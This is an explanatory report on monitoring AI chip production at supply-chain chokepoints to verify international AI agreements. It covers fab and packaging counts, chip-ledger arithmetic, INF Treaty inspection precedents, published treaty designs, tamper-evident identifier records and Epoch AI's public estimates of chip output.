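# Monitoring AI chip production at supply-chain chokepoints instead of at host facilities

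## How AI chips are made, and what can be counted along the way

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Thousands of these chips work together in an AI data center, and the number in a country limits what anyone can train or run there. An international agreement to restrain AI could therefore cap the computing capacity of a data center or a whole country, and the parties would want a way to check that the others complied.

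AI chips can be checked at the data center or at the factory. Checking at the data center requires facility access, which means inspectors or instruments go inside, and the host state, where the chips run, has to let them in. Chip production has several chokepoints, steps that only a few firms in the world can perform, so most output passes through them. Those firms are in a handful of supplier states, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Production accounting means recording how many AI chips these firms make and where each one goes, starting at the factory. It requires the supplier states' consent and, at least on paper, nothing from the host state.

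### From the lithography machine to the data center

AI chips are made in fabs, factories that use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds EUV lithography machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and print coarser patterns. EUV machines are easy to count because they are very large and come from a single maker. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, shows one at an Intel plant that weighs 165 tons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use the number of machines in a fab, or even its floor area, to put an upper bound on the chips it can produce.

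Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips but leave the manufacturing to other companies. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these chips, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan. The company that orders a chip from TSMC is not always the one whose name is on it. For example, Google buys its TPUs from the US chip company Broadcom, which places the orders with TSMC. TSMC has also begun producing chips abroad. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first Arizona fab is increasing its output, that the second was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and that the third should follow in September 2027.

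A fab produces wafers, each carrying many dies, the single pieces of processed silicon that go into chips. An AI chip contains one or more dies, so anyone counting has to specify whether they are counting dies or chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI notes that Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell chip contains two, so the number of chips was 3 million.

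Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component of the chip, sit beside the dies. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make most HBM and ship it to TSMC. TSMC then combines the dies and memory into one chip in a step called advanced packaging; its version is called CoWoS. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Packaging is therefore probably the best single point at which to count finished chips.

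Packaging may become a less convenient place to count AI chips. TSMC's chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July 2026, and Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that outside packaging firms are expanding and that Intel offers a competing technology, EMIB. A month earlier, TSMC and the packaging company Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to build up advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Each new packaging plant adds another set of records to check, and some of these plants will be outside Taiwan's jurisdiction.

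The finished chip then goes into a server. Nvidia (2026) names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet in its *2026 Annual Report* among the contractors that assemble and test its products. The most common Blackwell product is a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia appears to sell only a minority of its servers fully assembled; companies such as Dell and Supermicro build or sell the rest. Up to this point, the chips have moved between a few dozen plants at most. They then go to cloud companies, AI developers, resellers and governments, and end up in data centers across the world.

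Knowing where a firm has its headquarters is not enough to tell which government can inspect its records. In their *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where it produces. Firms headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has one position by headquarters and four by production. Liu and Turobov think neither connection alone gives a government control. For example, inspectors would need American consent to enter TSMC's Arizona fab, but the company's central order records are in Taiwan.

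### Whose consent each kind of check needs

A government that wants to know another state's computing capacity can watch from outside, go in, or ask the factories.

States can monitor data centers remotely without anyone's permission. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and waste heat, analysts can study power consumption, and insiders can provide information. Wasil and colleagues class these methods as "national technical means", an arms-control term for monitoring that a state can do on its own. They expect such methods to reveal large sites, but note that a data center could be hidden by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant. Even when a site is visible, its power draw gives only a rough estimate of its computing capacity and an even rougher estimate of its number of chips.

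Facility access offers the most detail but needs the host state's consent. Inspectors can compare the identifiers on the chips with a declared inventory, look for tampering and, if the chips keep activity logs, examine what they have been used for. Wasil and colleagues find the New START treaty between the United States and Russia a suggestive precedent because it provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors counted specific items such as the reentry vehicles on a missile. A state that consents can still admit inspectors to its declared sites and not disclose another.

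Production accounting needs the consent of the supplier states: Taiwan for wafers and packaging, South Korea for most of the memory, the Netherlands for the list of lithography machines, and the United States for the Arizona plants and the chip designers' sales records. Wasil and colleagues instead classify inspections of chip factories as dependent on access, because they have the suspected state's own factories in mind, and they count customs data as a national technical means. A suspected state with its own fabs, such as China, can veto inspections of them, but it can't veto inspections of the foreign fabs that make the chips it imports.

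In February 2026 the United States licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of the H200, an older AI chip, to specific customers in China, on the condition that every chip first be inspected in the United States. The license shows that a supplier state can require inspection before export. But Nvidia had earned nothing under the program when it published its annual report that month, so there is little evidence yet of how well the inspections work.

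### The arithmetic

Production accounting rests on an identity that any warehouse uses. Let P be the number of chips made, E the number that went to other states and stayed there, and S the number scrapped or lost for good. A host state that can get chips only from this production holds H chips, and

H ≤ P − E − S.

The right-hand side is a ceiling. A second subtraction gives the unaccounted chips, U. If L is the number of chips whose owner and location somebody can document, including those destroyed in front of witnesses, then

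U = P − L.

Here is the calculation once through, with invented numbers, for a host state called B.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made in the supplier states | 1,000 |
| Delivered to other states and found there | 600 |
| Scrapped before witnesses | 50 |
| **Ceiling on what B can hold** | **350** |
| Delivered to known buyers in B, by the shipping records | 250 |
| **Unaccounted chips** | **100** |

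B has admitted no one, but the other parties know that it holds at most 350 of these chips, and probably about 250. The 100 unaccounted-for chips may be in B, in a third state or in a forgotten warehouse. Whether that margin is tolerable depends on the agreement. If 300 chips were enough to break the rule, the count could not show whether B had complied. To settle the question, the other parties would have to inspect B or locate at least 51 of the missing chips elsewhere.

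The ceiling depends on the count of 600 chips in the other states, which requires either facility access there or a good deal of trust in paperwork. If 40 of those chips move to B after the visit, B can hold 390 chips while the ledger still shows a ceiling of 350. Moving a chip from its declared buyer or place to an undeclared one is called diversion.

The ledger also has to include chips that B bought before the counting began (legacy stock) and chips that it makes in its own fabs. If B has 120 of the first kind and 30 of the second, the true ceiling is 500. Both additions are plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, made up roughly 6 percent of the AI chips of 2025.

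The same bookkeeping can be applied to components, where it can expose chips that were never counted in P. Epoch AI tracks advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging wafers and HBM as inputs to AI chips. For example, 1,000 declared chips with two dies each account for 2,000 good dies. If the fab's records show that it sent 2,300 good dies to the packaging plant, and the plant can document that it spoiled 200, then 100 dies are missing, enough for 50 undeclared chips. To hide those chips, someone would have to falsify the fab's and the packaging plant's records in matching ways, and probably the memory supplier's too.

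### From chips to computing capacity

A ledger that counts chips gives old and new chips the same weight. The usual unit for an agreement about computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

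Chip counts and computing capacity can give quite different pictures of production and holdings. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the capacity, 何 reports, because many of its chips are weaker models. To convert a chip count into capacity, an inspector therefore has to know the model of every chip. The result is still based on specification sheets, and actual performance can fall short of it.

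### Counting items and weighing material

Arms control has long used ledgers of this kind, mostly for nuclear material, and some of that experience is discouraging. Plutonium in a processing plant is a bulk material that flows through pipes as a solution, sticks to equipment and goes out with the waste, so operators know the quantity only by measuring it. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its instruments are accurate to 1 percent, its books can be off by 80 kilograms even if nothing has been stolen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Gaps in such a plant's accounts are normal and can conceal theft.

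Chips are discrete items, so they can be counted exactly. Each one can carry a unique identifier, as Wasil and colleagues recommend for AI chips, so that inspectors can check where a particular chip is as well as whether the total is right. The nuclear field also uses unique identifiers where it can. For example, each of the IAEA's tamper-evident seals has its own number. A gap in an item count can still have an innocent explanation, such as a clerical error or a lost pallet, but unlike measurement error, these are specific events that someone can look for.

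One stage of chip production is more like plutonium accounting, because counting items isn't enough. Inspectors can count wafers, but the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, varies from batch to batch, and the fab knows it far better than they do. If 1,000 wafers carry 60 dies each, a fab that reports a yield of 60 percent when the real one is 70 percent has 6,000 undeclared good dies. Inspectors could verify the yield by also counting the rejected dies and watching their destruction, but this would require a much more intrusive presence on the factory floor.

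Customs statistics are a poor substitute for factory records, because they sort goods by value and category. According to *How does semiconductor trade work*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chip output and makes about a tenth, so it should import about 15 percent. Its reported chip imports in 2023 were only 3 percent of the world total, and together with domestic production they account for only half of its consumption. Presumably much of the rest arrives inside finished goods. Two countries can also record the same trade very differently. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion going out.

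### The first buyer and the present user

A factory ledger can establish how many chips of each model exist and who bought them first, but the first buyer is often a middleman. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and firms that build servers for others. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its fiscal year 2026 data center revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. A verifier would need the server makers' sales records to confirm that estimate, and perhaps their customers' records too.

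Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish who uses it. Most developers of frontier AI models rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A company in one state can rent computing time in another without any chips crossing a border, which is why Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimate of chips smuggled into China. Production records also contain no information about what a chip computes. A thousand chips that answer customers' questions and a thousand that train a forbidden model would look the same in those records, so an agreement that restricts training would need other evidence to tell them apart.

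Engineers have tried hardest to close the gap left by chips moving after they are sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduces work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on location verification, methods that let regulators determine a chip's physical location. Combined with a factory ledger, these methods could keep E and L up to date without another round of visits. Wasil and colleagues warn that an owner could alter the hardware or fake the location, and that the advanced chips already in circulation were built without these mechanisms.

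## Treaty designs that start the count at the factory

Most published designs for an AI treaty use the factory count to give inspectors a list of chips to look for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to detect AI training runs above an agreed size. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would read the records on a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for what they found.

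Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and an agreement forbids training runs of about 10²⁵ operations. To finish such a run within 30 days, the company needs at least 3,800 of its chips. If a share q of all its chips holds an incriminating record, n random inspections miss every one of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A few of the 3,800 chips will have recorded nothing that month, so q is about 3.6 percent rather than 3.8 percent. With 63 inspections, the chance of a miss is about 10 percent. Shavit puts the workload at 771 inspections a year.

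Suppose the company has another 4,000 chips in a building that it never declared, and trains the model there. Inspectors would find nothing in the 771 inspections, however carefully they worked. They need a count of all the company's chips that doesn't come from the company.

Shavit would count chips using a directory of chip owners, kept by an international consortium of governments. The consortium would monitor the production lines of the most advanced fabs, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. Each firm that handled the wafers after they left the fab for cutting and packaging would be responsible for anything that went missing in its possession. When a chip reached its final owner, the consortium would enter the chip's unique number and the owner's name in the directory. The owner would have to report any later sale or damage.

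Random inspections would also test the directory. An inspector would pick a number from it and ask to see the chip, and an owner who had secretly sold that chip couldn't produce it. Owners who don't want inspectors inside a data center could send the selected chips to a neutral site, though the host state would still have to let the chips leave. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could do the work, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

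An inspectorate could instead look for data centers and count the chips in them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this is the less reliable approach against a determined state. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they expect a state could hide it. Twenty such sites, linked over a network, could perhaps do the same work as one site with 100,000 chips. Most data centers contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks, so inspecting every one would cause a lot of offense and yield little information.

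### Watching the fab

A directory that starts at the fab is only as accurate as the count made there. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) lists ways a state or company could get AI chips to an undeclared place and matches each with methods that nuclear inspectors have used. Baker's hypothetical agreement would require states to report their AI chips and the machines that make them, and to keep the chips only in declared kinds of places, such as data centers and warehouses. Baker presents the agreement to show that the methods exist and does not recommend adopting it as it stands.

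| Way of cheating | What could expose it | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Making more chips than reported | Instruments on the machines, the fab's purchases of materials, monitors at the gates | Supplier state |
| Running undeclared machines in a declared fab | Inspections, checks of the floor plan, purchase records, monitors at the gates | Supplier state |
| Building a secret fab | Satellites, sales records of firms that equip fabs, inspections of suspect sites | Nobody's for satellites; supplier states' for the records; the suspected state's for inspections |
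| Taking chips in transit | Cameras on the journey, spot checks on arrival | Supplier and host states |
| Moving chips out of a data center | Spot checks and cameras inside | Host state |
| Pretending to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction site | The state where the site is |

The IAEA's term for checking a floor plan is design information verification. A state hands over the plans of a plant, and inspectors compare them with the building during and after construction, partly to look for secret rooms. Inspectors can also compare purchase records with reported output. If a fab buys enough material for 12,000 wafers but reports making 10,000, it has to explain the other 2,000. Instruments on the production line give a third figure for output.

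Baker counts at least five layers of defense against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites, but that count assumes inspectors can enter data centers. When chips reach their declared owner and then leave again, both methods Baker lists for detecting the move take place inside the owner's building. If the host state keeps inspectors out, the remaining option is to search for the chips' new location using satellites, purchases of data center equipment, or an informant.

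*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to protect chip design and production against tampering and finds that no single technique is sufficient. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips. It also suggests using neutral third parties as verifiers, since chipmakers are secretive about their processes.

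### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, let each side post inspectors outside one of the other's plants for thirteen years. It entered into force on 1 June 1988, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Americans chose the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, which had made the SS-20 missile, and the Soviets chose the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

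Each side sent 30 people to live and work beside the other's plant, but they never went inside. According to Baker, a fence with sensors or cameras closed off the perimeter, and anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated exits, with advance notice. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the Soviet inspectors at Magna checked every departing vehicle long enough to carry a missile. The rules also banned open tunnels out of the plant and required notice of incoming helicopters and cranes except in emergencies.

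Votkinsk was harder to monitor because it still made intercontinental missiles, which the treaty allowed. To tell them from SS-20s, the Americans brought CargoScan, a machine that took X-ray images of railcars. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls it the only part of verification behind schedule, and reports that opponents of the treaty in Washington used the delay as evidence that peace could not be verified. The two governments did not settle the equipment and procedures for both plants until December 1989, according to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviets then raised further concerns, and the Americans agreed to technical and operational changes before CargoScan went into operation at the end of March 1990, 22 months after the treaty took effect. A similar delay at a chip fab could let a whole generation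 of chips leave before the count was complete.

The method would need a lot of adapting for chips. A guard at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too short to hold a missile, but a valuable load of AI chips fits in the trunk of a car, so monitors at a fab would have to check every parcel. They would also have trouble identifying the chips they found, because, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. An engineer can still tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for matrix arithmetic, but a guard at the gate can't inspect chips that closely.

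The INF monitors also had a different purpose, which was to find banned missiles. Once they had confirmed that a missile was legal, it was no longer their concern. Monitors at a chip fab would expect thousands of legal AI chips to come out every day, and would have to record each one and pass the record to whoever was responsible for the next stage.

At both missile plants, the state under inspection was also the host. The Soviet Union could hold up the scanner at Votkinsk because the plant was on its own territory, and it accepted the inspectors partly because it had its own inspectors in Utah. Soviet officials often brought up the treatment of their inspectors in talks with the American commanders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history. Taiwan, by contrast, would host foreign monitors at its factory gates for the sake of an agreement about other countries' data centers.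 A state suspected of cheating couldn't obstruct those monitors, but the INF experience is little guide to whether a third country would accept them.

### From the gate to the data center

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Article VI, on chip production, goes further than Shavit's or Baker's proposals because it includes a power to shut production down.

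A new organization, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the monitoring. Monitoring would cover the fabrication of HBM and processor dies, then testing, packaging and server assembly, and would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data center. Any plant that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips until it could be. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but they would need the consensus of the treaty's governing council to sell chipmaking machines. MIRI treats the machines more strictly because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built up a chip industry and then left the treaty could keep producing chips for much longer. The council could also cap yearly production to prevent members from stockpiling chips before leaving.

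The design tracks components between plants through a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held each item and when. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the important plants register with a central verifier, and each firm documents the storage and transfer of the components it handles. Inspectors visit the fabs, audit inventories and interview employees. Scher and Thiergart expect that fab inspections could begin within a year if governments were determined to have them. Their plan is harder to apply to older chips than to new ones, because millions of older chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally.

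Custody records can fail through small, plausible losses. Say a server maker signs for 1,000 chips, delivers 990 and reports that the other ten broke during assembly. Those ten may have been thrown away or sent to an undeclared buyer. MIRI's draft counts a broken chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction. Nobody can therefore add chips to S, the scrapped or lost chips in the previous section's ledger, just by reporting a loss. The draft also requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and allows inspectors to watch it.

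Even so, the custody record in Article VI ends inside the host state's data center, because somebody has to see that the chip was installed there. Article V gives members 120 days to declare every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s and move it to a facility that inspectors can reach. Article VII requires continuous on-site verification of what the chips are doing, using inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. If the inspectors can't establish that a use is permitted, the chips must be switched off. MIRI uses the production count to make facility access more complete and doesn't suggest that the count could replace it.

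### A list that nobody can quietly edit

All of these designs depend on records that a government might later want to change. Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, proposes a cheap way for TSMC to protect its records now, before any treaty exists. Modern dies carry a unique identifier, which the fab writes into the silicon during testing by blowing tiny fuses. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. A blown fuse can't be restored, so someone with ordinary electrical access can spoil an identifier but can't change it to a number of their choice. To do that, they would have to take the chip out of its package and rework the circuit with an ion beam.

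Cankaya infers that TSMC has an archive of these identifiers, since it needs them to trace manufacturing faults. Under the proposal, TSMC would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the archive and keep the archive itself private. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and any change to the data gives a different one. TSMC would hash the identifiers in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single string was left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final string is its root.

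A toy version has four chips, each with one die, and the identifiers 21, 34, 58 and 73. It combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 7 and the second by 3, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. Later, somebody tries to hide the third chip by changing its entry from 58 to 59.

| Step | Original list | Altered list |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the first two identifiers | 49 | 49 |
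| Combine the last two identifiers | 25 | 32 |
| Combine the two results (the root) | **18** | **39** |

TSMC published 18 when it made the list. An inspector who later receives the altered list gets 39 and knows that the list has changed. A forger could beat this toy rule by also changing 73 to 4, which brings the result back to 18. With a real hash function, no existing computer could find such a substitute.

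The tree also lets an inspector check one chip without seeing the whole list. Suppose police seize a chip with the identifier 58. TSMC supplies the neighboring entry, 73, and the result for the other pair, 49. The inspector combines 58 with 73 to get 25, then 49 with 25 to get 18, which matches the published root. In a real tree, the neighboring entry would also be a hash, so TSMC wouldn't have to reveal the neighboring chip's identifier. For a list of a million dies, the check takes about 20 hashes.

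The published root shows that the list hasn't changed, but the list could have been false from the start. Cankaya finds this far-fetched, because someone would have had to make unregistered chips before any government had much reason to want them, and pressure TSMC without a single employee talking. This is a fair answer for chips that TSMC made years ago, but a weaker one for chips it will make while governments are negotiating a treaty. By then a government would have a reason to keep some chips off the list, and an accurate root for the older chips wouldn't prevent that.

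A false list carries some risk for whoever made it, because any chip found with a genuine TSMC identifier that isn't on the list is evidence of hidden production. But a state with a secret data center will try to keep its chips from being found. Comparing the list with other evidence is better protection. That evidence could come from the instruments and purchase records in Baker's scheme, or from the packaging plant's count of the dies it received. The packaging plant's records are needed anyway to turn TSMC's list of dies into a list of finished chips.

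Cankaya concedes that the list doesn't show where the chips went, and calls this the harder question. The list could be extended with a method from a 2019 paper by Zhang and Guin, in which each company in the supply chain adds a digital signature when it passes a chip on. The signatures would show which company last acknowledged having a missing chip, but not whether that company was a genuine business, since a front company can also sign.

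Reading the identifier also requires an inspector to connect an adapter to the circuit board's test pins. This is easy with a seized chip in a laboratory, but if the chip is in use in a data center, the owner has to let the inspector in or send the board out. A list of numbers that the owner submits is much weaker evidence, because anybody can copy a number. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary.

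### New chips and hidden old ones

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability, so an agreement may have to control smaller and smaller groups of chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask which kinds of verification would still work as this happens. They sort the measures in eight published proposals into three tasks: controlling what known chips do, getting every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding existing undeclared chips. They think the last task would fail first.

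Their evidence is mostly about cooling and electricity. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for its building. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site; if somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice. They also acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

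A fab remains just as large and conspicuous when the number of chips needed for a dangerous project falls from 100,000 to 1,000, so tracking new chips there doesn't get harder. Monitors record every chip that comes out, whether it is going to a large data center or a small one. If they miss none, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can be added to the hidden ones afterward.

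Chips that already exist would still matter for years. Shavit expects them to become gradually less important as newer chips get faster. MIRI disagrees, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. MIRI's argument is stronger for a treaty with a fixed limit on training. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 hidden H100s would reach that limit in about 28 hours, however many new chips were monitored elsewhere. The hidden stock could be large, since Epoch AI's public records don't identify the owners of up to several million chips.

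Koopmanschap and Barten are probably too optimistic about losses among new chips. They accept that diverting enough chips for a violation gets easier as the number needed falls, but maintain that tracking does not break down at any particular size. Suppose the monitors follow a million new chips a year and lose one in a thousand. A cheat who collects every lost chip needs a century if a violation takes 100,000 chips, but only a year if it takes 1,000. So an agreement that controls smaller groups of chips needs better tracking, and with MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, a loss rate that sounds excellent would be far too high.

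### Fabs that the monitors cannot enter

Koopmanschap and Barten's case for tracking new chips also assumes that monitors can follow the output of every relevant fab or that somebody can stop production there. They argue that a halt is feasible as a last resort because so few plants are involved. It would be easy to see whether production had stopped, but their analysis doesn't address how to get a government to stop it. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

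They argue that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. If simpler fabs become good enough, those will still be easier to find than the small data centers that inspectors would have to look for by then. This seems right, but a government could also keep a fab out of the count by building it openly and refusing to let anyone in.

China is the obvious case. MIRI describes a narrow supply chain but mentions China's emerging chip industry as an exception. If China joined MIRI's proposed treaty, Article VI would oblige it to admit monitors to its fabs or stop making AI chips there. If it stayed out, the members could refuse to sell it chips and machines, but they would have no right to count what it made. MIRI's fallback, a worldwide ban on new AI chips, has the same gap, because someone would still have to check that the fabs were making only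 other kinds of chips.

Even one uncounted fab can matter a lot to the ledger. State B in the earlier example could hold at most 350 imported chips. If its own fabs have made between 30 and 300 more, the ceiling is between 380 and 650. Better records in Taiwan won't narrow that range, so monitors would need access to B's fabs. A state that makes its own chips is both supplier and host, which makes Votkinsk a much closer precedent. There, the Soviet Union let foreign inspectors watch the gates of its own missile plant in exchange for the same right in Utah.

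## Epoch AI's count of world production from public records

Nobody is counting AI chips at the fabs for a treaty yet, so anyone who wants a world total has to estimate it from outside. Epoch AI does this using company accounts, executives' remarks, press reports and analysts' estimates. Its estimate needed no government's consent, so it is a useful baseline for judging an official count, which would have to be much more accurate to be worth negotiating for.

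### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's production is the easiest to estimate because the company publishes its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts the small part from software and cloud services, divides the rest among Nvidia's chip models according to what executives told investors, and then divides each model's revenue by its average price. Here is a simplified version of the calculation for the H100 and its upgrade, the H200, from February 2024 to January 2025.

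| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's computing revenue | $102.3 billion |
| Hardware only, at 97 percent | $99.2 billion |
| H100s and H200s, at 80 percent of that | $79.4 billion |
| Divided by an average price of $28,200 | **2.8 million chips** |

The full model produces quarterly estimates. Those published with Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* total about 2.7 million of these chips for calendar year 2024.

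The price is the least certain input, since Nvidia rarely discloses it. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. The simplified calculation gives 3.2 million chips at the low price and 2.5 million at the high price. Press reports from that year gave a wider range, from $20,000 to $40,000 per H100. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue is for other components.

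Huang's statement about Blackwell shipments gave outsiders a rare chance to test Epoch AI's model. Besides the 3 million Blackwells, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The model estimates 2.54 million Blackwells and 4.3 million Hoppers. Its total is only 2 percent below Huang's, partly because the Hopper overestimate offsets some of the Blackwell underestimate. The Hopper figure also isn't an independent test, because Epoch AI had raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement. Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate for it is 460,000 chips, or 15 percent, below Huang's figure.

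Counting Google's TPUs requires more guesswork. To estimate shipments for the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI started with Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for a fiscal quarter. It subtracted 40 percent for networking equipment and assumed that Google's TPUs made up 85 percent of the remainder, which left about $5.5 billion. After dividing by estimated prices and adjusting for Broadcom's fiscal calendar, it estimated 441,000 TPUs, with a 90 percent range of 261,000 to 628,000.

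Amazon has disclosed some volumes for its Trainium2 chip, and the size of its known data centers sets a minimum for the total. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, reports how many units it makes and sells, but only for all its products combined. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead combines outside analysts' estimates. It describes the resulting ranges as "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally.

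Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. In most of its 90 percent ranges, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, so a world total should be more accurate than its parts. But if Epoch AI has Nvidia's prices wrong, it will probably have them wrong in the same direction for several quarters.

### How many chips there are

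Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This implies a world total of about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten take a total of 20.2 million from Epoch AI's data. They call these chips, but the figure also appears to be in H100-equivalents. China's portion, 1.12 million, matches Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of computing capacity. It is also too small to be a chip count, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Huawei sold at least 1.3 million AI chips in China in 2024 alone.

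Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were new that year. That total is already out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add some 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to a little over 50 million. A factory count that began in January 2026 would then cover about 60 percent of the capacity existing at year's end.

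Epoch AI's estimates leave out some chips. The count begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. It doesn't include every small manufacturer, and it treats sales of the L40, one of Nvidia's weaker data center chips, as zero. It also doesn't subtract retired chips. These omissions make little difference to a world total, because recent chips make up most of the capacity. They would matter more under an agreement with a limit as low as the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft.

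### Checking the chips against their components

Epoch AI uses estimates of chip sales to calculate how many wafers and how much packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) must have used. It then compares these amounts with estimates of the world's supply. If the four needed more HBM than the world produced, for example, the chip estimate is too high. If they needed much less, other buyers may have bought the rest, or the chip estimate may be too low.

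For a chip with one die, the wafer calculation is

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of good dies × share of packages that work).

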